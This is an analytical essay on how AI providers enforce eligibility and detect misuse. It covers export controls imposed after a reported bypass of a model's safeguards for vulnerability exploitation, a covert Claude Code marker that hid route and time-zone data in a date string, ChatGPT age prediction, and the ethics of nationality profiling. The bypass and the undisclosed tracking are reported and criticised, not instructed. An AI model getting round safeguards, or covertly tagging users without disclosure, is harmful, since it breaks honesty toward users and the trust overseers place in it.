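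Both uses were new. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that remote access to software is not an export unless it transfers technology or source code. Users of Fable 5 receive answers, not the model itself. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't cover it. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

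Critics objected to the order's breadth as much as to its legal basis. Commerce has regularly used private letters like this one to require licences for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) contrasts that practice with this order, which applies to every foreign national anywhere. The regulation's diversion clause concerns specific countries, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying it to people regardless of their country or purpose.

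#### Whether nationality fitted the problem

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration.

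*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, reproduces a bipartisan letter in which four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to Anthropic's models, what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, and whether anyone had asked the company to fix the flaw before the order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

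There is a reasonable case for restricting access in an emergency. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If a government believes that the safeguards on such a model have failed, limiting who can use it may be the only immediate protection. Mayer Brown, although doubtful about the law, accepted that the fear of foreign military use had some factual basis.

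Even so, nationality was a poor basis for the limit. The bypass depended on the prompt, so it would have worked equally well for an American criminal. A foreign intelligence service could also recruit an American or use an American's account. The rule also applied to hospital staff in Canada and to the foreign engineers who maintained the model's safeguards at Anthropic.

The government soon changed the criterion. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. This was still an eligibility rule, but it relied on knowledge of particular organisations and their work, so there was no longer any need to distinguish a German engineer at an approved company from her American colleagues. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also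 asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Fable 5 stayed off until the government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and it returned for users worldwide the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had added a check on conduct by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, whoever the user is. Commerce's AI testing centre examined the classifier. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic also agreed to coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use.

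The classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. But these blocks depend on what people ask, and the company can reduce them by improving the classifier. Better software would not have made foreign nationality a better indicator of an attack.

### The hidden marker in Claude Code

The time zone check in Claude Code supported both an eligibility rule and a search for misuse. Claude Code normally sends requests straight to Anthropic, but a setting lets users send them through another server, such as an employer's gateway or a reseller's relay. In *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, Schmalbach (2026) inspected the program and found that the check ran only when someone had changed this setting.

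Claude Code then compared the server's name with a concealed list of 147 domain entries, which included large Chinese companies, cloud providers and suspected resellers. It also searched the name for eleven keywords, such as "deepseek" and "moonshot", and read the computer's time zone. It recorded the results in the line that gives the model the date. The apostrophe in that line was one of four nearly identical characters, depending on which list had matched, and the date had slashes if the computer was on Shanghai or Urumqi time and hyphens otherwise. All eight combinations look like an ordinary date to a person reading the line.

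The marker therefore did not show where anyone was. Schmalbach found no lookup of the user's network address. He also did not capture live traffic, so his inspection showed how the program wrote the marker but not what Anthropic did with it. In an article published by Huxiu, *Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机* (2026), a Chinese blogger who had lost one of two paid accounts in a wave of bans that week connected the bans with the marker, but the timing is weak evidence that the marker led to the bans.

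Thariq Shihipar, the Anthropic engineer who called the check an experiment, said it launched in March. According to The Decoder, he also said that stronger measures had since replaced it and that the team had been meaning to remove it. The first version containing the check came out on 2 April, and its release notes did not mention it.

The three inputs differ in how useful they are as evidence. A connection through a known reseller is good evidence of unauthorised resale. An AI laboratory's name in the server address suggests who the user works for or whose service they use, and might justify a closer look at the traffic. The time zone only supports a guess about the user's country.

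#### Whom the marker caught and whom it missed

Some errors arise even if the only aim is to enforce the regional rule. The code published in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) shows that the first entry on the domain list, "cn", matched every address under China's national domain. An eligible Swedish manufacturer would be marked if its staff in Stockholm used a gateway registered under that domain. So would an eligible programmer in Vancouver who uses her employer's gateway and keeps her laptop on Shanghai time because her team's clients are there.

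The errors are much more serious if the aim is to find people who are copying the model, because the marker looks the same for a programmer in China who sends twenty requests a day through a reseller as for an operation that sends millions.

The marker also could not detect many cases that Anthropic's rules cover. It checked for Chinese time zones but not Russian, Iranian or North Korean ones. It would not mark a Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore that used an ordinary corporate gateway, although the ownership rule bars that company. It also would not mark a laboratory in a supported country that was distilling Claude.

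Thereallo thought the check made sense in principle but concluded that it mostly penalised ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate setups. That seems right for the marker used alone, but it could have been more useful as a supplement, for instance to help investigators identify the laboratory behind a group of accounts they had already caught sending coordinated traffic. Anthropic had not published a detailed account of the feature by 7 July, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026), so outsiders could not judge how well it had worked.

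#### The objection to secrecy

Much of the criticism was about Anthropic hiding the check. Claude Code can read a user's files and run commands, so users rely on it to do what Anthropic says it does. Schmalbach accepted that Anthropic had good reasons to look for resellers and did not think anyone had proved the feature was spyware. He called it "covert route fingerprinting" and argued that Anthropic could have blocked unsupported servers or disclosed that it collected this kind of data. Thereallo likewise proposed using a documented data field and mentioning it in the release notes.

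A company has a fair reason to keep some misuse signals secret, since publishing them helps the people it is looking for. That reason is weaker for an eligibility rule. Anthropic had publicly announced its exclusion of China, and it could have announced that it checked for compliance without listing every address. Instead it kept the check secret, and the secret lasted about three months.

Anthropic removed the marker at the start of July. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, then banned its staff from using Claude Code at work from 10 July, according to *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026), an article in a newspaper that Alibaba owns. On 8 July, China's industry ministry told users, through a vulnerability database it runs, to uninstall or upgrade the affected versions. Anthropic replied that users in China were never supposed to have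 the product, as reported in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026).

Anthropic's reply is correct about eligibility, but it does not address the complaint of a developer in Stockholm or Vancouver who was entitled to use the product and to know what it recorded.

Alibaba's ban also did what Anthropic's ownership rule was meant to do. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) cites a source who told Reuters that Alibaba faced legal and compliance risks if Anthropic caught it breaking the terms, while an individual has little to fear. A published rule can thus influence large companies even where detection is poor, though it has much less effect on a lone programmer with a reseller's account.

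### Ways of establishing location, ownership and nationality

A company with an eligibility rule needs a way to apply it. The main methods establish different facts, and each admits some ineligible users and excludes some eligible ones.

| Method | What it can establish | Eligible people it may shut out | Ineligible people it may let in | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared location | What the user says | People who choose the wrong country or have moved | Anyone who gives a false answer | Low |
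| Network address | Where the connection appears to come from | People whose employer routes traffic through another country | People whose traffic comes out in a supported country | Moderate, since repeated records show a person's movements |
| Payment country | Where a bank issued the card | Students and migrants who keep a card from home | Residents of an excluded country who hold a foreign card | Moderate, since it involves financial data |
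| Ownership records | Who owns a company | Firms with outdated records | Firms whose owners sit behind several layers or in countries with closed registers | Low for staff, higher for private owners |
| Identity documents | Name, age and usually nationality | People without valid papers or who fear handing them over | Users of somebody else's verified account | High, since a leak exposes documents that people cannot easily replace |

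A provider must first decide which of these facts its rule depends on. A passport is good evidence of nationality but poor evidence of location. An American in Shanghai, where Anthropic does not offer Claude, would pass a passport check, while a Chinese student in Toronto would fail one even though the regional rule does not exclude her. If the rule is about location, her Chinese bank card should not count against her either.

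To enforce a rule about location, a company can usually start with just the user's declaration and a check of their network address. It has little reason to ask for more unless the two disagree, in which case it can ask the user to explain or provide further evidence. This affects far fewer people than demanding documents from everyone. If the address check wrongly placed 0.1% of 10 million users in an excluded country, an automatic ban would shut out 10,000 people who had broken no rule.

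Payment data are most useful as supporting evidence. The Decoder reported that many Chinese developers use Claude with foreign phone numbers and credit cards, so a card from a supported country is weak evidence of where its holder is. A company that already handles payments can check the card's country with almost no extra work, but it should expect many innocent mismatches between card and location among migrants and international students.

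An AI company can better check ownership when a business signs a contract. It can ask the customer to name its controlling owners, compare the answer with public registers and require notice of any change. This takes time and would be excessive for a freelancer who wants a twenty-dollar subscription. But it would have identified a subsidiary openly owned by a Chinese company, which no time zone check could do reliably.

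Nationality is the hardest of these traits to check because the simplest methods do not measure it. If a law requires the check, the least intrusive arrangement may be to have the employer, who often already holds the documents, certify which staff may use the model. The AI company then needs only the certification and not a copy of each passport, although it has to trust the employer's controls. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to map which foreign nationals could reach the restricted models, directly or through other software.

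Whatever method the company uses, it should keep the result separate from its misuse scores. Disguising one's location is deceptive conduct, and it is evidence that a user has broken the regional rule. But in a country where the company does not sell its service, a student and a distillation team both need some unauthorised route to reach it. Among users there, taking such a route therefore has a likelihood ratio close to one for distillation, and the company can tell the two apart only by what they do once connected.

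## Inferring age from how someone uses a chatbot

Age also determines what a user is eligible for, but the usual location checks don't show it, and a fifteen-year-old who wants the adult version of ChatGPT can enter a false birth date. OpenAI therefore estimates users' ages from how they use the service, largely from behaviour such as when they are active and what they ask about. The system thus uses behaviour to infer a personal trait, which then determines which answers users get.

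OpenAI needs to estimate users' ages because it chose to admit teenagers and treat them differently from adults. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* compares keeping teenagers out to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they turned 18. *Building towards age prediction* (2025) puts teenagers' safety before privacy and freedom when the company's principles conflict. The company also acknowledged that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age.

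### How ChatGPT makes the estimate

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. The model considers the user's stated age, the age of the account, the hours of activity and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a person talks about. OpenAI has not published how much weight each signal carries. *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, classes the method as age inference, which relies on behaviour, whereas age estimation can work from a face.

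Adults can show any of these signals. A teacher who prepares algebra worksheets, for example, discusses the same topics as her pupils. Combining the signals helps, but the model has little to combine when an account is new.

When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, it defaults to the under-18 version. The estimate can override the birth date a user gave at registration. It can also change, so an adult who has used the normal version for months may lose it. Repeated estimates create more chances for error. If the model reassessed every adult monthly and was wrong 1% of the time at random, about 11% of adults would be placed in the under-18 version at least once a year. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, so fewer adults would be affected, but each of them would be misclassified more often.

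### What changes, and how an adult gets out

OpenAI has called its under-18 version ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users are placed in it automatically if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. It runs in the same app, with extra settings and filters. A filter that teenagers cannot turn off reduces graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. The teen version also steers homework questions towards a tutoring mode and shows no advertising. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, it hides explicit search results by default in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser.

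The account stays open throughout. If a new estimate moves an adult out of the normal version, they get an email and a prompt to verify their age with Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. After a successful check, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting that user's age. In other situations, such as when a new account has been in teen mode from the start, whether the user can verify their age depends on the account.

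This meets several of the conditions for a fair eligibility rule. The company names the rule, tells the user about the change and lets them correct it, and anyone can look up their age category in the settings. But correcting the estimate requires more sensitive data than making it did. A selfie may also fail to show that a nineteen-year-old with a young face is an adult, and they might then need to provide an identity document.

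### Errors in both directions

OpenAI's announcements give no error rate for adults placed in teen mode or for minors left in the adult version. Evidence about misplaced adults is mostly anecdotal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults, including paying subscribers. Some objected more to the identity check than to the mistake, and one said they would delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Such complaints show that the error happens but not how often, because some misplaced adults never notice and others don't complain.

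The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's age model at times took roughly 12% of minors for adults. With about 100 million users under 18 a week, that would be 12 million people. The figure emerged in March 2026 because OpenAI was planning to let adults generate erotica. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* reports that the prospect of minors getting in raised alarms within the company. OpenAI postponed the feature and has since strengthened the age model, so the current rate may be lower.

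A later test suggests that some minors are much harder for the system to identify. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, runs a Youth AI Safety Institute, whose testers opened accounts with adult birth dates and then behaved like children. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes about 1,000 prompts over a week on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to teen mode. Even after the testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it, the accounts stayed in the adult version.

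If each account had a 12% chance of escaping notice and the errors were independent, even two accounts would both escape less than 2% of the time. But the accounts were similar, so their errors probably weren't independent, and adults pretending to be children may still use the chatbot at the times adults do. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* also notes that all its test accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area. Even so, a real thirteen-year-old who lies about her birth date will also start with a new account, and the test shows she could spend at least a week in the adult version.

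The result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to choose the under-18 version when it has incomplete information. A week-old account offers little information, and these accounts contained strong evidence of youth. The system may weigh the stated birth date heavily, or it may need more than a week to estimate age. The statement "I'm 13" is not conclusive, since a novelist might write it in a character's voice and a child might borrow a parent's account. But it is much better evidence of age than the time of day, and it could at least prompt a request to confirm.

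Identifying a minor is useful only if teen mode then protects them. Youth AI Safety Institute testers found that teen mode refused explicit sexual role play. But Fowler reports that, for prompts that clinicians had judged to need a crisis resource, the share of answers naming a hotline fell from 33% before the August launch to 23% afterwards. Teen mode may not have caused the fall, since the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds of testing. Still, these results weaken the argument that protecting minors justifies wrongly placing many adults in teen mode.

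Outsiders cannot yet judge how often age prediction is wrong. In August, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age. Child-safety experts interviewed for Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* wanted extensive independent testing. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027, but it has not committed to including error rates for age prediction, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

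OpenAI could use its own records to estimate roughly what share of the users it moves to the under-18 experience are adults. The share who later prove they are adults would be a minimum. To estimate both this error and how often minors are treated as adults, OpenAI could invite a random sample of all users to verify their age, regardless of the model's prediction, though those who accepted might differ from those who refused.

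### How the threshold trades one error for the other

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and a tenth of them belong to minors. ChatGPT's mix is probably similar, given its 100 million users under 18 and the billion weekly users that OpenAI claims. The model gives each account a score, with higher scores for users who seem younger. Assume that the scores of adults and minors form bell curves of equal width, with averages 2.5 standard deviations apart. That gap is invented, since OpenAI has not published one. The service moves every account that scores above the threshold to teen mode.

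| Threshold | Minors missed | Adults moved to teen mode | Share of moved accounts that belong to minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300,000 (30%) | 220,000 (2.4%) | 76% |
| Medium | 120,000 (12%) | 830,000 (9.3%) | 51% |
| Low | 50,000 (5%) | 1,770,000 (20%) | 35% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium protects 180,000 more minors but wrongly restricts 610,000 more adults, or between three and four adults for each additional minor. Lowering it from medium to low wrongly restricts about thirteen more adults for each additional minor protected. A company that considers one unprotected minor as bad as ten restricted adults should therefore choose the medium threshold. OpenAI's policy of choosing teen mode in doubtful cases amounts to a low threshold, although its documents do not include a figure.

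At the medium threshold, minors are only about nine and a half times as likely as adults to be moved. A signal with that likelihood ratio would be nearly useless for finding 100 misusers among 10 million accounts. It works tolerably for age because minors are common, the main reason guessing age from behaviour is more practical than guessing who is planning an attack.

However, the table makes the model look better than it is, because many teenagers state their real age and need no prediction. If half of the minors do so, the model has only 500,000 left to find among the same nine million adults, and only about 35% of the accounts it moves at the medium threshold would belong to minors. The company needs better evidence to reduce both errors at once, and the test accounts suggest that some of it is already in the conversations.

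### Stricter weapons limits for predicted minors

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems. The same post covered police referrals and other measures against violence. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that the limits will apply even when a question appears harmless.

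When a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI is also working to extend this caution to anyone its system predicts is a minor, even if their chats give no hint of violent intent. OpenAI said the new safeguards would begin rolling out within weeks but gave no date for this extension.

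A thirty-year-old who works nights and opened her account last month might ask how home alarm sensors can fail. If the model classifies her as a teenager, she may get a vaguer answer than her neighbour would to the same question, although neither has mentioned breaking in or hurting anyone.

One argument for the rule is that conduct will not reveal every dangerous user. A boy planning to attack his school can ask a plain question about a weapon without giving his reasons. OpenAI concedes that it is still working out how to recognise warning signs reliably, and an age limit does not depend on them. OpenAI also bases its teen protections on research into how adolescents differ from adults in impulse control, risk perception and susceptibility to peers. Societies commonly set age limits on buying weapons for similar reasons, without assuming that each teenager intends to harm someone.

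The restriction is mild compared with a ban or a call to the police. The user keeps the account and can still ask how to prevent or de-escalate violence. Constantin (2026) confirms in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that adults can still have the limit lifted through Persona.

The limit is harder to reverse for a real teenager. A sixteen-year-old who hunts with her parents and wants to know how a rifle's safety catch works has done nothing wrong, but an identity check would only confirm that the limit applies to her. Nothing she does on the service can lift it before she turns 18. Almost all the minors under the rule will be like her, since very few teenagers plan attacks.

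An adult wrongly classified as a teenager can correct the error, but she has to show her face or a document to a company she may never have heard of, just to ask a question that others can ask freely. Some adults will refuse, and others will have no valid documents. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* questions OpenAI's premise that teenagers' safety and privacy must conflict, while granting that the premise is not entirely wrong. Persona's quick deletion of documents reduces the conflict, but it is little help to someone who doesn't trust the promise to delete them.

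The rule may also miss the teenagers who worry OpenAI most. Someone hiding a plan also has a reason to hide their age, and the Institute's test accounts show how effective a false birth date can be. The age rule would add nothing in such a case, though the conduct-based limits would still apply if the user's chats showed warning signs.

On balance, the limits are defensible as an age rule, though they would not be defensible as a way to identify violent people. A service can reasonably give teenagers less practical detail about weapons even if they are no more dangerous than adults. But the age prediction should not raise an account's misuse score or make a reviewer more likely to read its conversations, because being sixteen is not evidence of planning an attack. ChatGPT should also tell users when it restricts an answer because of their age category. Otherwise, an adult who gets a restricted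 answer cannot tell whether OpenAI has mistaken her for a teenager or a threat, and a passport can correct only the mistake about her age.

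## Deciding whether origin or demographic traits may be inputs

A misuse score that includes nationality, unlike an age limit, makes a user more suspect because of where she comes from. Such a trait sometimes adds real information to a conduct signal, and in those cases any reason to ignore it has to be ethical or legal rather than statistical.

### The argument that all evidence generalises

The best-known defence of profiling is the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. He starts from the point that nobody can judge other people without generalising. A request for malware counts against a user because many people who make such requests want to attack someone, although a few are preparing a class on computer security. Liu and Liang (2020) set out the same challenge with an everyday case. If one person calls another "sweetie", an observer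 infers that they are a couple, but only because couples usually talk this way and other people usually don't. The evidence seems to be about these two people, yet it depends on a statistical pattern.

If all evidence relies on generalisation, a profile can't be wrong merely because it generalises. Schauer therefore separates good profiles from bad ones on other grounds, such as whether the stereotype behind them is false or self-fulfilling. But he doesn't think accuracy is enough, since even a sound generalisation may have to give way to justice. He answers one objection to profiling but doesn't show that any particular profile is acceptable.

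One of his examples, which the Harvard Gazette (2003) describes, is the psychiatrist James Brussel, whose profile of New York's "Mad Bomber" in the 1950s correctly identified the man's religion and ethnic background. Brussel reasoned from the evidence in a known series of crimes to the traits of the person who committed them. A company that gives every Chinese user a higher score reasons in the opposite direction, from a trait to an offence that may never have happened. Its investigators work more like Brussel when they find hundreds of accounts copying a model and then use the request data to identify the laboratory behind them. They already suspect the accounts because of their conduct, and use the trait only to help identify who is responsible.

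*Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) turns a similar intuition into a general argument. It accepts that all evidence rests on generalisations and that none points uniquely to one culprit, but argues that profiling evidence has no bearing on guilt because it is not specific to the case. This view seems too strong for screening, where a trait can change the odds enough to affect whom a company should check first. It is a good rule for the final decision about an account, though. A reviewer deciding whether a user copied Claude should rely on evidence that copying would have produced, such as thousands of near-identical prompts, rather than on the user's nationality.

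### When accurate profiling might be justified

In *Racial Profiling* (2004), Risse and Zeckhauser examine the hardest case, police who consider race when deciding whom to stop. They define racial profiling as police action that relies on race, ethnicity or national origin "and not merely on the behavior of an individual". By analogy, a company would be profiling even if it used nationality only to rank accounts it had already flagged for conduct.

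This defence of police profiling rests on two assumptions and fails if either is false. The first is that membership of some groups correlates with certain crimes. The second is that police who use this correlation prevent more crime than they could by other means at the same cost.

Black drivers in the United States often deeply resent stops based on racial profiling, but Risse and Zeckhauser's main claim is that most of the hurt comes from racism elsewhere in society, which a stop brings to the surface. They call this expressive harm. For comparison, men between fifteen and forty commit a disproportionate share of violent crime, and hardly anyone, including those men, takes offence when police pay them extra attention. Risse and Zeckhauser therefore argue that a fair calculation should count only the harm that profiling adds to what would exist anyway. They believe this addition is modest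 but admit they can't prove it.

Counting harm this way can miss how it accumulates. If a bank, an airline and a chatbot company each count only the harm their own checks add, each can find its contribution modest, even when all three flag the same person for their nationality. Risse and Zeckhauser answer a related objection by arguing that profiling, unlike most racist practices, serves a useful purpose, but the bank and the airline could say the same about their checks. Hosein (2018) also gives weight to history and social context, and concludes that profiling African Americans or Muslims is impermissible even where it reduces crime, while profiling white men may be permissible. Both accounts imply that a company can't judge a trait by its predictive value alone, because the same extra check may harm one group much more than another.

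Williams (2010), in *Risse and Zeckhauser on Racial Profiling*, objects that a trait can correlate with a harm without being causally connected to it. He imagines a society where platinum blondes have a higher rate of a serious sexually transmitted disease, and argues that doctors there would not be justified in profiling them. One might reply on the doctors' behalf that a causal link isn't necessary if the test is quick and private. The example still points to a practical danger, which is that people can't tell when a correlation will stop holding if they don't know why it exists.

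Even if Risse and Zeckhauser are right about the police, their argument applies less well to AI companies. They limit it to cases where investigators must decide quickly or deal with large numbers of people, and they accept that elsewhere there is usually a strong case for using much more information about individuals. An AI company has millions of users, but it also has a record of what each of them typed. Risse and Zeckhauser also reject searching everyone as impracticable outside confined places such as airports, but AI companies already run classifiers on every prompt.

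### Treating people as individuals

A common reply to Schauer is that a company should treat people as individuals. In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) agrees with Schauer that this can't mean giving up generalisations. He bases the duty on respect for people's autonomy, their capacity to shape their own lives. On his view, a decision-maker should give reasonable weight to evidence of what a person has chosen to do, where it is available, and should not assume that her choices simply follow from her group membership.

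Eidelson's standard allows some uses of a trait, but a company violates it by holding two years of a programmer's ordinary requests and letting her time zone outweigh them. Since an AI company nearly always has some evidence of conduct, the standard is more demanding for it than for a police officer watching cars go by.

Hinsch's *Differences That Make a Difference* gives the example of employers who hesitate to promote women because more women than men leave promising careers for family reasons. Even if the statistic is correct, the decision seems unfair to an ambitious woman who never considered leaving, partly because her employer could have looked at her own record.

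Evidence about individual conduct can still flag innocent people. A vaccine researcher who asks about a failing virus experiment may be flagged for that request, but she can explain what it was for. A user flagged for being born in Chengdu can't respond in the same way, because the flag isn't based on anything the user did.

### Who carries the errors

A second reply is that profiling can reduce the total number of mistaken reviews while concentrating them on innocent members of the profiled group. Suppose reviewers have time for 129 of the 1,080 accounts flagged in the ten-million-account example. If they choose at random, they will review about 119 innocent people, 12 of them from the higher-risk group. If they start with that group, they will review only 100 innocent people, but all 100 will belong to it, which makes an innocent member about eight times as likely to be reviewed as under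 random selection.

Risse and Zeckhauser agree that such a burden needs a justification. Societies often impose unequal burdens for a common good, as when they conscript young men or build a runway next to somebody's house. Risse and Zeckhauser think this is fair if it meets a set of conditions they call Functioning Reciprocity. The nature of the good must require the unequal burden, and people must widely accept that the good is important. A democratic process must give everyone's interests proper weight. The burden must be one that citizens can reasonably bear, and other groups must carry burdens for other goods in their turn.

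An AI company's detection rules don't meet these conditions. Users have no vote on the rules, and many live outside the country whose security the company wants to protect.

Where reciprocity is missing, Risse and Zeckhauser would still accept an unequal burden if the group gains more than it loses or if innocent people are compensated. They argue, with qualifications, that African Americans might gain from profiling because most crimes by African Americans have African American victims. In AI misuse, whether the flagged group gains depends on the harm being prevented. Chinese users would gain as much as anyone if a company prevented an engineered epidemic. If it stopped a Chinese laboratory from copying its model, the benefit would go mainly to the company and its country, and a Chinese programmer in Toronto would get little in return for the extra suspicion.

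A software company can compensate users more easily than police can compensate drivers they stop, because it can credit accounts automatically. A credit might be enough for an hour's delay, but it would not make up for a researcher's missed deadline, and some people would find the payment insulting.

### Conduct as something people can choose

*The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, by the philosopher Sophia Moreau, helps explain why it matters that people can choose what they do but not where they were born. Moreau argues that discrimination can deny people a freedom they have a right to, the freedom to make decisions about their lives without having to factor in the burden of other people's assumptions about their traits. An Iranian physics student in London may decide not to ask a chatbot about reactor cooling because she worries how the question will look next to her name. She has lost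 some of that freedom even if her question would not have been flagged.

The blog post *Two Cheers for Ignoring Plain Facts* argues that if employers may not judge applicants by a group average, members of a group with a poor average have more reason to invest in themselves. Similarly, a user who knows that only conduct counts has a reason to avoid suspicious conduct, whereas someone flagged for her origin gains nothing by avoiding it. Risse and Zeckhauser expect profiling to deter crime within the targeted group, though the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has argued that people outside it may then offend more.

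The argument from choice only partly matches the distinction between conduct and profile signals. An employer is part of a user's profile, but most people choose their employers to some extent. A request to polish clumsy English is conduct, but nobody chooses a first language. Nobody chooses their age either, yet an age rule seems much less unfair than a nationality rule because almost everyone is young for a time. Designers would do better to ask whether an innocent person could avoid the flag without an unreasonable burden. A flag on requests to polish English fails that test even though it is based only on conduct.

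### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of the childcare costs of about 583,000 households. From 2013, the tax authority's benefits office used a risk classification model to select applications for manual checks. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reconstructed how the model worked in its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

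The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It gave each new application a score between 0 and 1 by comparing it with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. Each month the 100 highest-scoring applications went to staff, who could not see which indicators had raised the scores.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Foreign nationality counted towards the score but could not make it high alone. On the May 2018 scorecard, the indicator's two possible values were nine points apart. Records show that the office used this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said it had done so since 2013.

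After a high score, staff could hold back the payment and ask the family for documents. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that parents who asked what was wrong often got no answer, and that a missing signature could be enough for the authority to demand back everything it had paid, which easily came to tens of thousands of euros. If staff had labelled a family as fraudulent and it owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence and refused repayment in instalments. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021, and 42,000 parents had come forward as victims by that June.

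#### What the investigators found

The data protection authority accepted that the office could use nationality to decide who was entitled to the benefit, because foreigners must be lawfully resident to qualify and the conditions for lawful residence depend partly on nationality. Using nationality in the risk model, however, was unlawful. The indicator treated a German who had registered with her Dutch municipality and was entitled to the benefit the same as someone with no right to live in the country. Combining nationality with registration or a residence permit would have been more accurate and less intrusive. The authority also found the indicator discriminatory because the difference in treatment was disproportionate to its purpose.

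It reached the same conclusions about the office's search for organised fraud. A criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and then claimed benefits in their names, and political pressure to catch such schemes was strong. Staff began to count applications by nationality and treated a shared nationality as a possible sign of organisation. After one alert concerning 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they retrieved data on all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality, about 40 to 50 times as many people as the alert covered. Yet the office also had much better evidence, such as logins for several applicants in quick succession from one internet address.

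Amnesty International called the model racial profiling. The government replied that checking for Dutch citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to accept because the result of that check changed the score.

The model was probably not the main cause of the scandal. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected 6,000 to 7,000 by October 2018, far fewer than the number of parents who later came forward. The recovery rules caused much of the harm, and Amnesty International itself presents the model as one part of a larger failure. Harsh consequences made a modest bias in selection far more serious than if wrongly selected parents had only had to send in a form.

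Accounts of the case also often confuse the nationality data the office kept with the data its model used. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* mentions dual nationality, and the office did unlawfully keep records of Dutch citizens' other nationalities. But the model did not use those records, and it counted a person with Dutch and Turkish nationality as Dutch. According to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, staff who handled applications could see a second nationality but did not select people by it. The news agency AP (2022) reported a separate fine of €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people.

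The office dropped the nationality indicator because retraining showed that it no longer improved the predictions. The tax authority attributed this to clearer public information and a better application form, which had reduced the number of mistakes. If so, nationality had partly been a proxy for difficulty with a Dutch form. The model had learned to predict incorrect applications, many of which came from people who were confused rather than dishonest.

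Denmark has similarly used nationality in a model that looks for people who have moved abroad while still claiming benefits. Fortune (2024) reports Amnesty International's finding that 90% of the cases the model opened were not fraud. A precision of 10% can be respectable when fraud is rare, so this figure alone doesn't show that the model works badly. It would be more useful to compare the model's results with and without citizenship as an input.

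### Why deleting the trait is not enough

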